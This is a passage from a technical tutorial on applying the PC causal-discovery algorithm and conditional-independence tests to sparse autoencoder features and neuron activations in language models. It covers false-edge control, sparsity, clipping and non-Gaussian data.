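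They used IDA, which Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann introduced in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008). IDA runs PC and then estimates the effect of gene X on gene Y by regressing Y on X and X's parents, once for each set of parents that the CPDAG allows. The 234 deletions provide about 1.25 million measured effects. The researchers treated the largest 10% as targets, so about 10% of the top pairs in a random ranking would be targets. IDA's top-ranked pairs included significantly more targets than those in a random ranking, and more than the top pairs from two regression methods, the lasso and the elastic net.

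This result supports the ranking of effects but not the graph. Deleting gene X can change gene Y directly or through other genes, so a large effect does not show that X and Y share an edge. IDA also does not need the whole graph to be correct. It uses only X's possible parents from the graph to estimate X's effect on Y, so errors elsewhere matter only if they change that set. A ranking can also be useful when many of its entries are wrong. However, when Colombo and Maathuis reran the analysis with the same genes in different orders, some orders gave rankings no better than chance.

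By analogy, a feature study could claim at most that PC can help choose which features to intervene on. But the analogy is weak because gene activity and SAE activations are distributed differently.

### Limiting the share of false edges

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for a shortlist. With 200 features and 100 prompts, it raises the correlation needed to keep an edge in round 0 from 0.26 to 0.47. A researcher who plans to check the edges by intervention can usually accept a few false ones if they make up a small part of the list.

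The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false edges among all edges returned. To keep it at or below a chosen rate f, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all M candidate edges from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most k · f/M. If f is 5% and the procedure keeps 300 of 19,900 pairs, the p-value cutoff is 0.00075. With 100 prompts, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.33, between the uncorrected and Bonferroni thresholds, and at most about 15 of the 300 edges should be false. The procedure requires independent p-values or a suitable form of positive dependence. A version that allows any kind of dependence would raise the correlation threshold here to about 0.38.

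Applying this to PC takes an extra step because PC tests each edge many times. An edge is in the true graph only if no conditioning set separates the pair, so the relevant p-value is the largest from these tests. PC-FDR, which Junning Li and Jane Wang published in 2009, tracks this value for every pair and applies an FDR procedure as the search proceeds. It changes how PC finds the skeleton but not its rules for arrowheads.

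PC-FDR guarantees the chosen FDR only in the limit of many samples and a fixed number of variables, when the tests detect every true edge. With few samples, PC may wrongly delete the edge between Y and its parent Z. If only conditioning on Z would have removed a false edge between X and Y, that false edge can then have a very small p-value in every test PC runs. Controlling the FDR at 5% also does not limit the share of edges that come from hidden common causes, because the features they connect really are dependent. Nor does it recover missed edges.

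### Resampling and shuffling

Resampling measures how much the graph depends on the particular prompts in the table. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws n prompts from the table with replacement, runs PC, repeats this perhaps 200 times and records how often each edge appears. An edge that appears in 90% of runs is stable, but that doesn't make it 90% likely to be true, because a false edge from a strong hidden common cause will also appear in almost every run.

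The bootstrap also increases the number of chance edges. Each resampled table keeps the chance correlations of the original and adds new ones, so the variance of z for an unrelated pair roughly doubles. About 7% of unrelated pairs then pass a test at the 0.01 level, or nearly 1,400 of the 19,900 pairs in round 0 instead of 199. Drawing half the prompts without replacement avoids duplicate rows.

Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, uses such halves and provides a bound. The researcher sets the method so that it returns e edges on average from a random half of the prompts, and keeps the edges that appear in at least a share π of the halves, where π is above ½. With M candidate edges, the expected number of false edges is at most

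e² / ((2π − 1) · M)

With M = 19,900, e = 100 and π = 0.9, this is about 0.6. With e = 300 it is 5.7.

The bound holds for finite samples if the method does at least as well as random guessing and every false edge is equally likely to appear. The second assumption is doubtful for features, because two features with a common cause or a chain between them are much more likely to get a false edge than two unrelated ones. Halving the prompts also reduces power. With 100 prompts, each half has 50, so an edge needs a correlation of about 0.51 to pass round 0 in 90% of samples of that size. Stability selection therefore gives a short list of strong edges and misses most weak ones.

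Shuffling the data gives an estimate of how many edges PC would find by chance. The researcher permutes each column of the table separately, so every feature keeps its firing rate and extreme values but loses any relation to the other features, and then runs PC on the shuffled table with the same settings. If PC returns 400 edges from the real table and an average of 120 from shuffled ones, chance could account for about 30% of the graph.

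This estimate omits the false edges that PC fails to delete between features related only through a third, because a shuffled table contains no chains or forks. The true number of false edges can therefore be much higher. If the prompts come from templates, permuting single rows also breaks up groups of near-copies, which makes chance correlations look rarer than they are. The remedy is to permute whole templates, provided there are enough of them and each has the same number of prompts, or to shuffle within templates if the analysis subtracts template means.

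### Choosing features before running PC

A researcher with 32,768 features will normally select some of them before running PC. Keeping 50 reduces the number of pairs to 1,225 and chance edges in round 0 to about 12. Power improves less, because with 100 prompts the Bonferroni threshold falls only from 0.47 for 200 features to 0.42 for 50.

How the researcher chooses the features matters more than how many remain. Choosing them using knowledge from outside the table does not bias the tests, and requiring a minimum firing rate normally does little harm. But choosing features by their correlation with the variable of interest, and then testing that correlation on the same prompts, invalidates the test. Suppose none of 10,000 features is related to a feature Y, and a researcher keeps the 50 with the strongest sample correlations with Y over 100 prompts. These are the top 0.5%, so their z values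 are all above about 2.8 or below about −2.8. All 50 therefore pass a test at a level of 0.01, and round 0 connects them to Y.

The selected features also become correlated with one another. Each has a sample correlation with Y of about 0.3, positive or negative, which adds about 0.09 to the size of the typical correlation between two of them. Round 0 then connects about 4% of these pairs instead of 1%. Conditioning on Y can remove the excess, but only if Y is in the table.

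The simplest solution is to choose the features on one set of prompts and run PC on another. This makes the tests valid again but leaves fewer prompts for each step. If new prompts are too hard to find, the researcher can include the selection in the shuffling check. To do this, they shuffle the values within each column of the full table, then choose 50 features and run PC as with the real data. Shuffling only the 50 chosen features would hide the bias, because it would destroy the chance correlations that led to their selection. When resampling, the researcher also needs to select features separately on each half of the prompts.

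Selection can also remove common causes from the table. A feature that influences both X and Y may correlate only weakly with the output and so be left out. PC then cannot condition on it, and the false edge between X and Y stays. Splitting the prompts does not prevent this, because the feature would be missing from the second table too. After finding an edge, a researcher can search the full dictionary for earlier features that correlate with both X and Y, then retest the edge conditional on each of them, using prompts that were not used in the search.

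## How non-Gaussian activations mislead partial correlation

The error rates and sample sizes calculated so far assume Gaussian activations. Most features are far from Gaussian, and adding prompts does not always fix the resulting errors. Two features can have a large partial correlation even though they are conditionally independent. If the table contains only a clipped version of a common cause, conditioning on the clipped version removes only part of the cause's influence. And when features fire rarely, a single prompt can produce a tiny p-value by chance.

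### What activations look like

An SAE feature's activation is never negative and is zero on most inputs. In a top-k SAE, the average firing rate is at most k divided by the dictionary size D. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses k = 32 and D = 4,096, so its features fire on 0.78% of tokens on average. Individual rates vary a lot. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares a new SAE design with a standard one, the median rate is 0.8–1.0% for features that only the new design found and 2.5% or more for features that both found. Dense features fire on 10–50% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, traced them to real signals in the residual stream, such as a token's position in its sentence. A few features also supply a disproportionate share of the total activation. Zhang and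 Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten features that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30%.

These rates are per token. If the table records each prompt's last token, a feature that fires on 1% of tokens will be non-zero in roughly 1% of the rows. Summing over 50 tokens would raise this to 39% if the feature fired independently at each token, but less if it tends to fire several times in the same prompt.

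Neurons in a gated MLP, the type used in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron i as

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) · uᵢ

where gᵢ and uᵢ are dot products of the layer's input with two weight vectors, and σ is a function similar to ReLU. The product is close to zero if either factor is, and very large if both are large. Statisticians measure such heavy tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. A Gaussian variable has a kurtosis of 3. If gᵢ and uᵢ were independent Gaussians with mean 0 and σ were exactly ReLU, aᵢ would have a kurtosis of 18.

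Some residual stream dimensions take very large values. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds higher kurtosis in early layers than in deep ones.

Residual stream dimensions can also be close to Gaussian, at least within one kind of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) grouped texts by label, such as the topic of a news article, and measured Llama-3.2-3B's activations separately for each group. The average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset. The average skewness was about 0, but this is weaker evidence because left-skewed and right-skewed dimensions would cancel in the average. Still, the Fisher z test probably suits residual stream dimensions over prompts of one kind better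 than SAE features. Haider and colleagues also found that the mean often differs between groups, so pooling several kinds of text would make the distributions less Gaussian.

### Zero partial correlation is not conditional independence

PC treats a partial correlation of zero as conditional independence. Baba, Shibata and Sibuya (2004) concluded in *Partial Correlation and Conditional Correlation as Measures of Conditional Independence* that the two are not closely related outside the multivariate normal distribution.

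Let Z be a standard normal variable, and let

X = Z² + U_X,  Y = Z² + U_Y

with independent noise terms of variance 1. Once Z is known, X and Y vary only through their separate noise terms, so they are conditionally independent. But their partial correlation given Z is 0.67. Z² has a variance of 2, so X and Y each have a variance of 3 and a covariance of 2, which gives a correlation of 2/3. The correlation between X and Z is zero, because X is high both when Z is very positive and when it is very negative. The best linear prediction of X from Z is therefore a constant, and subtracting it removes nothing. Justus and Vieira (2026), in *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas*, give the general formula for this example, 2/(2 + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. As the noise shrinks, the partial correlation approaches 1.

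With 50 samples, a partial correlation of 0.67 gives a z of about 5.5, so PC would keep the false edge between X and Y. It would also usually delete the true edges from Z to X and from Z to Y, because both correlations are zero. The resulting graph connects only X and Y, so it is wrong about all three pairs.

Few features are likely to depend on the exact square of another, so a more realistic case is X = max(0, Z) + U_X and Y = max(0, Z) + U_Y, where two later features respond only to positive values of a recorded direction Z. When the noise variance is 1, the partial correlation given Z is 0.08, and PC would need about 1,700 samples to detect it with 80% power. But when the noise variance is 0.1, the partial correlation is 0.48, which PC would usually detect with 50 samples. The error therefore depends on how much of X and Y comes from the nonlinear part of their relation to Z.

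The error disappears when the features' regression on the conditioning variables is linear. *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) cites a theorem by Baba and colleagues that conditional independence then implies a partial correlation of zero. Only one of the two features has to meet this condition. If Y depends linearly on Z, subtracting the linear prediction leaves only Y's own noise, which cannot correlate with anything that X gets from Z.

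Partial correlation can also be zero when two features are dependent. In the gated neuron above, suppose g and u are independent Gaussians with mean 0. This is a reasonable starting point, since Shabalin and Piotrowski note that the two weight vectors are approximately orthogonal. With σ as ReLU, the neuron's activation has a correlation of 0.56 with u but zero with g, although the network calculates it from both. The gate g controls how much of u passes through, but u is positive as often as it is negative, so a higher g does not change the average activation. The partial correlation between the activation and g given u is also zero. PC will therefore usually delete the edge between the neuron and its gate, however many samples there are.

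The same can happen when the scale of all activations varies together, so that on some prompts every feature takes more extreme values than usual, in either direction. Elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate t, describe such data. According to *A cautionary note*, variables with a joint elliptical distribution are never conditionally independent unless the distribution is normal. A perfect independence test would then keep every edge. A partial correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation, as *Dependence in elliptical partial correlation graphs* (2020) explains. But a graph based on partial correlations may be more useful than one in which everything is connected.

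Replacing the activations with ranks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, showed that rank-based partial correlations can converge to a non-zero value even when two variables are conditionally independent. Avoiding this error requires independence tests that allow for curved relations.

### When the table contains only a clipped feature

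Clipping loses information that no independence test can recover. Suppose that two later features depend linearly on a direction Z,

X = Z + U_X,  Y = Z + U_Y

where Z and the noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1, but the researcher records only R = max(0, Z). If the table contained Z, the partial correlation of X and Y given Z would be 0. Given R, it is about 0.21. The covariance of X and Y is 1, and a linear fit on R removes 0.73 of it. It also reduces the variances of X and Y from 2 to 1.27, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.27/1.27.

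With 300 samples, this gives a typical z of 3.7, and PC keeps a false edge between X and Y. With 50 samples, z is about 1.4 and PC deletes the edge. The smaller sample gives the correct skeleton, but only because the test is too weak to detect the remaining correlation. PC starts to keep the edge at around 150 samples. If a graph gains edges as a researcher adds prompts, some of the new edges may therefore be false.

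With enough data, a test that allows for curved relations would still keep this edge, because X and Y are dependent given R. When R is positive, it equals Z, so no dependence between X and Y remains. But in the half of the samples where R is zero, Z still varies between zero and large negative values, and X and Y have a correlation of 0.27.

A higher threshold makes the problem worse. If R is non-zero only for the highest 5% of values of Z, the partial correlation rises to 0.46, and at 1% it rises to 0.49. The correlation without conditioning is 0.50, so conditioning on a feature that rarely fires barely controls for the direction behind it. At a firing rate of 5%, PC would usually keep the false edge even with 50 samples.

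The example applies when later parts of the network depend on the direction rather than the clipped feature. This is a realistic concern for SAE features because the SAE is not part of the network. A later neuron takes a dot product with the whole residual stream vector, including any amount of Z that the SAE sets to zero. Clipping therefore adds to the SAE's reconstruction error and can hide a common cause.

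For a neuron in a ReLU MLP, the network itself does the clipping, and the MLP writes only the clipped value to the residual stream. If X and Y depend linearly on that value, their partial correlation given R is zero. But the direction the neuron reads is still in the residual stream, so the problem returns if X and Y also read that direction.

Researchers can avoid clipping by recording the dot product of the feature's direction with the residual stream. Sun and colleagues did this when they looked for features that track a token's position, because they suspected that the direction carries information about position even when the feature's value is below its threshold. But the dot product also includes small contributions from every other feature whose direction overlaps.

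Some dense features have a partner that records the half of the signal they miss. Sun and colleagues found that most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. If one feature records max(0, Z) and its partner records max(0, −Z), the first minus the second is Z. If both are in the table, PC can condition on the pair in round 2 and remove the false edge between X and Y, which it can't do with only one of them.

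### When features rarely fire

If two features are fully independent, the Fisher z test has the right error rate in large samples even for non-Gaussian data, as long as their variances are finite. The sample size needed depends on how often the features fire.

Take two independent on–off features that each fire on 3 of 300 prompts. The probability that they coincide on at least one prompt is

1 − (297 · 296 · 295) / (300 · 299 · 298) = 0.03

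A single chance co-activation is enough to produce a sample correlation of 0.33 and a z of 5.8. The p-value is about 5 in a billion, but such a co-activation occurs in 3% of such pairs.

A stricter significance level does not help. Among 200 independent features of this kind, about 590 of the 19,900 pairs would coincide at least once and get an edge in round 0. The Bonferroni correction would normally prevent this by raising the critical value to 5.03, but every one of these pairs exceeds it. The next table shows the same calculation for features that fire more often, with 300 prompts and 200 independent features:

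| Prompts on which each feature fires | Error rate at a level of 0.01 | False edges in round 0 | False edges with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 593 | 593 |
| 15 | 3.2% | 639 | 7 |
| 30 | 0.5% | 97 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian features, for comparison | 1.0% | 199 | 0.01 |

At a firing rate of 10%, the uncorrected test is no longer too lenient, but the Bonferroni correction still allows about 50 times as many false edges as it should. The p-values become inaccurate first in the extreme tail, which matters when a researcher tests thousands of pairs. The shuffling check still gives a realistic estimate of how many false edges arise by chance.

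*Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, for example, uses an SAE that activates 13 of 256 features on each input and builds each graph from 300 examples, so the average feature fires about 15 times. The graphs contain the 64 features that fire most often, which should be less affected than the average feature.

Features that never fire in the sample cause a different problem. A feature with a firing rate of 1% has a 37% chance of staying at zero on all of 100 prompts. Its column then has no variance, and its correlation with any other feature is zero divided by zero. *Causal Concept Graphs* reports that such columns produced invalid values in a correlation matrix and left one of its comparisons unreliable. In PC, the result depends on how the test is coded, because in most programming languages any comparison with an invalid value is false. A program that deletes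 an edge when z is below the critical value would keep all of the feature's edges, while one that keeps an edge when z is above it would delete them all. Removing these columns before running PC avoids the problem.

When two features are independent only given a third variable, a large sample does not guarantee the right error rate. Suppose features A and B fire only on prompts about medicine, where their values are independent. Medicine is the topic of 10% of the prompts, and the table has an on–off column for it. The partial correlation of A and B given the topic is zero, but only the medical prompts provide information about it. With 300 prompts, about 30 are medical, but the formula for z uses a sample size of 300, so the test rejects independence for more than 40% of such pairs instead of 1%. The rate is about the same with 3,000 prompts because the share of medical prompts is still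 10%. Running PC only on the medical prompts would avoid the error.

Simulations that estimate PC's error rates should therefore not use Gaussian data if the real features are sparse. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, has a more suitable model. By default, its firing rates follow a power law, so a few features fire often and most fire rarely, and activation sizes are drawn from a Gaussian with negative values set to zero. These defaults are modelling choices rather than measurements, so a researcher with a real table of activations can use the firing rates observed in it instead.

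### Extreme values

One extreme prompt can also create an edge between features that are never exactly zero. If two features are unrelated on 299 prompts but both lie 10 standard deviations above their means on the 300th, their sample correlation is about 0.25 and z is 4.4. In Gaussian data, the largest of 100,000 values would be only about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) found that real activations are sometimes much further from the mean than that.

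A large value that is the same on every prompt doesn't distort a correlation, because a correlation subtracts each feature's mean. But Simon and colleagues found that dimensions with such constant offsets can still affect SAE features. Before training, features aligned with the offset fire on every input, while features that point away from it are dead, meaning they never fire. Training corrects this slowly. The problem was severe in several protein and image models, but SAEs could be trained without dead features on the language models they tested.

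Extreme values that vary between tokens have a larger effect. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which activations vary most. The share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in GPT-2. If the other 3% were spread evenly over the remaining directions, activations along two randomly chosen directions in GPT-2 would typically have a correlation of around 0.9, positive or negative, and the table would consist largely of near-copies of PC1.

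In some models, the extreme values occur mainly at the first token. Leaving this token out reduced PC1's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Recording only the last token of each prompt should therefore largely solve the problem in Llama but not in Qwen.

Averaging over all tokens can make prompt length a common cause of features that have extreme values at the first token. If a feature is always about 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere, its average is about 100 in a prompt of ten tokens and 50 in a prompt of twenty. All features of this kind vary with prompt length, so they correlate with one another. Leaving out the first token removes this correlation too.

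SAE features can inherit the dependence on PC1. Delisle and Tan found that each dictionary contained 38 to 106 features that together reconstruct PC1, about 1% of those that ever fire. In the most affected models, these features dominated the ranking by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions worsen when a feature is set to zero. They also differed between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained on the same data. Choosing the most important features for a graph may therefore mostly select features that another SAE would not contain. Delisle and Tan avoid this by removing PC1 from the activations before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. For features defined as directions, subtracting PC1 from the residual stream before taking dot products has a similar effect, but it also removes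 any influence that passes through PC1.

### Features that never fire together

Rare firing also hides mutual exclusion, where one feature's activity rules out another's. If two features each fire on 1% of samples and never coincide, their correlation is only

(0 − 0.01 · 0.01) / (0.01 · 0.99) = −0.01

The Fisher z test needs about 65,000 samples to detect, at a level of 0.01, that two features that never fire together are dependent. A better test would not help much. Independent features with these firing rates would fire together in one sample in 10,000, so we would expect no coincidences in 300 samples whether or not the features are independent. Even a test that counted coincidences exactly would need about 50,000 samples before finding none would be surprising for independent features.

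Mutual exclusion is easier to detect between features that fire often. If two features each fire on a share f of the samples, their lowest possible correlation is −f/(1 − f), which occurs when they never fire together. The Fisher z test can detect this complete exclusion once f reaches about 13% with 300 samples, or about 20% with 100. The opposite pairs of dense features that Sun and colleagues found fire well above these rates. Two features that each fire on 30% of samples and never coincide have a correlation of −0.43, so PC will usually connect them, although both are in the same layer and neither influences the other.

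Positive relations do not have this limit. Two features that always fire together have a correlation of 1, however rarely they fire. With a few hundred prompts, PC will almost certainly miss the edge if one rare feature switches off another, but it could easily find the edge if the first feature switches the second on with equal strength.

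## Independence tests that do not assume Gaussian data

A researcher can replace the Fisher z test in PC with one that suits sparse, heavy-tailed activations, but no replacement works for all continuous data. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) considered all distributions in which X, Y and Z have a joint density. They proved that if a test wrongly rejects independence with probability at most α whenever X and Y are independent given Z, it also rejects with probability at most α whenever they are dependent given Z. At a level of 0.01, such a test would detect even a very strong dependence at most 1% of the time, however many samples we collect.

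The proof encodes X in the later decimals of Z. Suppose a test often detects that X and Y are dependent given Z. On one prompt, X is 0.83 after rounding and Z is 0.417296351. Keep the first six decimals of Z and write the digits of X after them, which gives Z′ = 0.41729683. Z′ differs from Z by less than a millionth, so the test will almost always give the same result with Z′ as with Z. (If six decimals are too few for a particular test, we keep more.) But Z′ determines X, so X adds no information about Y once Z′ is known, and the two are independent given Z′. The test therefore rejects independence too often in a case where it holds. The full proof also adds a little noise so that the new variables have a density.

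The theorem does not apply when the conditioning set is empty or when Z takes only a few values. In the first case, shuffling one column gives a valid test for any distribution, so round 0 of PC is unaffected. In the second, we can test whether X and Y are independent at each value of Z and combine the results. On–off features in the conditioning set are therefore not a problem in principle, but they are when there are few prompts.

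For a continuous Z, every useful test has to assume something about how X and Y depend on Z. Shah and Peters illustrate this with X and Y that each equal f(Z) plus separate noise, where f(z) = exp(−z²/2) · sin(az). X and Y are independent given Z for every a, but f oscillates faster as a grows. At each of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, their own test rejected independence more often than the chosen 5% for some value of a. The researcher should therefore choose a test whose assumptions are plausible for the features in the table.

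### Ranks instead of values

The smallest change to PC is to replace each activation with its rank among the prompts. Naftali Harris and Mathias Drton analysed this version, Rank PC, in 2013. It assumes a nonparanormal distribution, which means that some increasing function of each feature would make all the features jointly Gaussian. Rank PC computes Spearman's rank correlation r_S for each pair and converts it to an estimate of the correlation between the underlying Gaussian variables:

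ρ = 2 sin(π r_S / 6)

Rank PC then calculates partial correlations and p-values as the Fisher z test does. Harris and Drton proved that it recovers the graph with many variables under conditions similar to those for Gaussian data. In their simulations, Rank PC did as well as ordinary PC on Gaussian data and considerably better on non-Gaussian data.

Ranks limit the influence of extreme prompts. In the earlier example, one extreme prompt gave two unrelated features a correlation of about 0.25, but it adds only about 0.01 to their rank correlation. When the data are Gaussian and the dependence is weak, a rank test needs only about 10% more samples than a test of ordinary correlation, so rank PC is usable with 50 prompts. It does not handle relations that rise and then fall, or a later feature that responds only to positive values of an earlier one, because rescaling each feature separately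 cannot make such data Gaussian.

The method fails for SAE features because many of their values are tied at zero. The conversion formula assumes that no two prompts have the same value, but a feature that fires on 5% of 300 prompts has 285 tied zeros. Programs usually give tied values their average rank, here 143, and the 15 prompts on which the feature fires get ranks 286 to 300. The ranks therefore contain little information beyond whether the feature fired. If the underlying Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.5 and both features fire on 5% of prompts, the formula returns about 0.21. Ranking also does not correct for rare features firing on the same prompts by chance.

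### Tests that allow curved relations

If we can predict X and Y well from the conditioning set S, we can subtract curved relations as well as linear ones. The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters propose, does this with any regression method. It predicts X from S and Y from S, multiplies the two residuals on each prompt to get Rᵢ, and computes

T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R)

Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, which gives the p-value. The main requirement is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Two moderately accurate regressions are enough, because an error in predicting X biases T only if the prediction of Y has a matching error.

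The GCM corrects a fault of partial correlation by dividing by the standard deviation of the products, which it estimates from the data. For the earlier pair of features that fire only on medical prompts, the Fisher z test had an error rate of more than 40% at a level of 0.01. The GCM's error rate should be close to 1%.

The GCM detects a dependence only if the covariance of X and Y given S, averaged over all values of S, is non-zero. Like partial correlation, it therefore misses the influence of a gate g on its neuron's activation a = σ(g) · u if u is symmetric around zero. Shah and Peters suggest also testing transformed versions of the variables, provided the researcher chooses the transformations without looking at the data. In this example, testing g against u · a would work, because their covariance is positive whatever the sign of u.

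With a sparse linear regression such as the lasso, the GCM can condition on more features than there are samples, as long as only a few of them matter. It could therefore test a pair given all recorded features in earlier layers, which avoids the near-cancellations that cause errors in round 0 of PC.

Kernel tests look for any kind of dependence. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are, for example

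k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2w²)

where the width w sets how close two values must be to count as similar. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) builds an n × n matrix of similarities between prompts for X together with S, and another for Y. It removes from both what S can predict, using a regression on the similarities in S, and computes

T = (1/n) · trace(K_X|S K_Y|S)

T is large if prompts that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y after this adjustment. If X and Y are conditionally independent, T has the distribution of a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, which programs usually approximate with a gamma distribution to get a p-value. The approximation is justified only for large samples, and the adjustment still requires relations smooth enough for the regression to learn.

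KCI's computation grows with n³, which matters little at 300 prompts. Two approximations, RCIT and RCoT, replace the full matrices with a modest number of random features, so their computation grows roughly in proportion to n. They are mainly useful with many thousands of samples. Choosing the kernel width w is more of a problem for sparse features. A common rule sets w to the median distance between pairs of samples. If a feature fires on fewer than about 29% of prompts, more than half of these distances are zero, so the median is zero and the kernel is undefined unless the program excludes the ties.

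Conditional mutual information takes yet another approach. It measures how much Y reduces our uncertainty about X once S is known, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given S. Averin and colleagues describe an estimator based on nearest neighbours. For each prompt i, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest prompt when all the variables count. It then counts the prompts within that distance when only S counts, only X and S, or only Y and S. With ψ for the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm, the estimate is

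Î = ψ(k) + (1/n) Σᵢ [ψ(kᵢ^S) − ψ(kᵢ^XS) − ψ(kᵢ^YS)]

The test computes a p-value by shuffling X only among prompts with similar values of S and recomputing Î each time. The estimator makes few assumptions but needs large samples, and it becomes less precise as S grows.

Ties also distort nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information. Suppose X, Y and S are three independent features with firing rates of 5%. On about 257 of 300 prompts all three are zero, so each of these prompts has far more than k neighbours at distance zero. With k = 5, each contributes about −4 to the average, although mutual information cannot be negative. An estimator by Octavio Mesner and Cosma Shalizi replaces k with the number of tied prompts, which makes the contribution about zero. A researcher who applies a nearest-neighbour test to SAE features should use an estimator like this, made for data that mix continuous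 values and ties.

### Counting when features fire together

For rare features, it can be better to record only whether each one fires. Contingency-table tests then compare counts of prompts. Every combination of on and off states in the conditioning set forms a stratum s, and within each stratum the test asks whether X and Y fire together more or less often than chance predicts. The likelihood-ratio version is

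G² = 2 Σ n_xys · ln(n_xys · n_s / (n_xs · n_ys))

where n_xys is the number of prompts in stratum s with states x and y, and the other counts are totals. The p-value comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each stratum.

This distribution is accurate only if the expected count in each cell is large enough, and a common rule asks for at least five. Each further feature in the conditioning set doubles the number of cells:

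| Features in the conditioning set | Cells | Prompts per cell, n = 100 | Prompts per cell, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 38 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 19 |
| 3 | 32 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 128 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Sparse features make this worse because they fill the cells unevenly. If three independent features in the conditioning set each fire on 10% of 300 prompts, we expect about 219 prompts in the stratum with all three off and fewer than one in the stratum with all three on. Even without conditioning, two independent features must each fire on about 13% of the 300 prompts for us to expect five prompts where both fire.

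Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of each possible number of coincidences directly. For two features that fire on 3 of 300 prompts each and coincide once, it gives a p-value of 0.03 instead of the Fisher z test's 5 in a billion. (The two tests are different and only share a name.) The next table shows how many coincidences each test needs at a level of 0.01 with 300 prompts and no conditioning:

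| Prompts on which each feature fires | Expected coincidences | Fisher z | Exact test | GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 1 | 2 | never enough |
| 15 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The GCM is very conservative with rare features, because the few prompts on which both features fire contribute both the covariance and most of its estimated variability. Two features that fire on exactly the same three prompts get a T of only 1.76, so PC would delete the edge between them. The exact test has the correct error rate without this loss of power.

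The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test extends the idea to conditioning sets. It subtracts the number of coincidences expected by chance from the number observed in each stratum, then sums the differences. The test has one degree of freedom regardless of the number of strata, so strata with few prompts do little harm. But it misses a dependence that is positive in some strata and negative in others.

Logistic regression avoids strata. One model predicts whether Y fires from S, another predicts it from S and X, and a likelihood-ratio test compares the two fits. Averin and colleagues warn that regression tests usually concern only the mean of Y, while conditional independence concerns its whole distribution. For an on–off feature, the mean is the probability of firing, which determines the whole distribution. The model must still correctly describe how that probability depends on S. A rough rule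 is to have ten firings per coefficient, so a feature that fires on 15 prompts supports one or two coefficients. If X and Y never fire together, the best estimate of X's coefficient is minus infinity, and ordinary software may return a meaningless p-value unless it adds a penalty.

Turning activations into on–off values discards their size. According to Averin and colleagues, such simplification can make tests more stable in very small samples but often weakens subtle dependencies that PC needs to find the right graph.

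### Shuffling within matched groups

Permutation tests can use activation sizes without assuming a distribution for them. The researcher groups prompts that have the same value of the conditioning variable, such as topic or template, and shuffles X within each group. This keeps the relation between X and the conditioning variable but breaks any further relation between X and Y. With B shuffles, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the unshuffled data. The test works with any statistic, including a partial correlation.

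If the prompts in each group have exactly the same Z and the prompts are independent, the error rate is correct at any sample size. For a continuous Z, the match is only approximate. For example, suppose X = Z + U_X and Y = Z + U_Y, where Z, U_X and U_Y are independent standard normal variables, and the prompts are sorted by Z into equal groups. X and Y are still correlated within the groups because Z varies there too. The correlation is 0.27 with two groups, 0.09 with five and 0.04 with ten. At 300 prompts and a level of 0.01, this would produce a false edge in about 16% of datasets with five groups and 3% with ten. Using more groups reduces the error but leaves fewer prompts to shuffle in each. Matching on three continuous features, with five groups for each, would create 125 groups for 300 prompts.

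The number of shuffles also limits how strict the test can be. Testing at a level of 0.01 requires at least 99 shuffles. With a Bonferroni correction for the 19,900 pairs among 200 features, each pair requires about 2 million, so a researcher would normally run that many only for pairs that already look promising.

### When a zero hides a value

A zero in an SAE column can mean that the feature's direction is absent from the residual stream, or that it is present but below the threshold. Single-cell measurements of gene activity have a similar ambiguity. They contain many zeros, some because the gene was inactive and others, called dropouts, because the instrument did not detect its activity.

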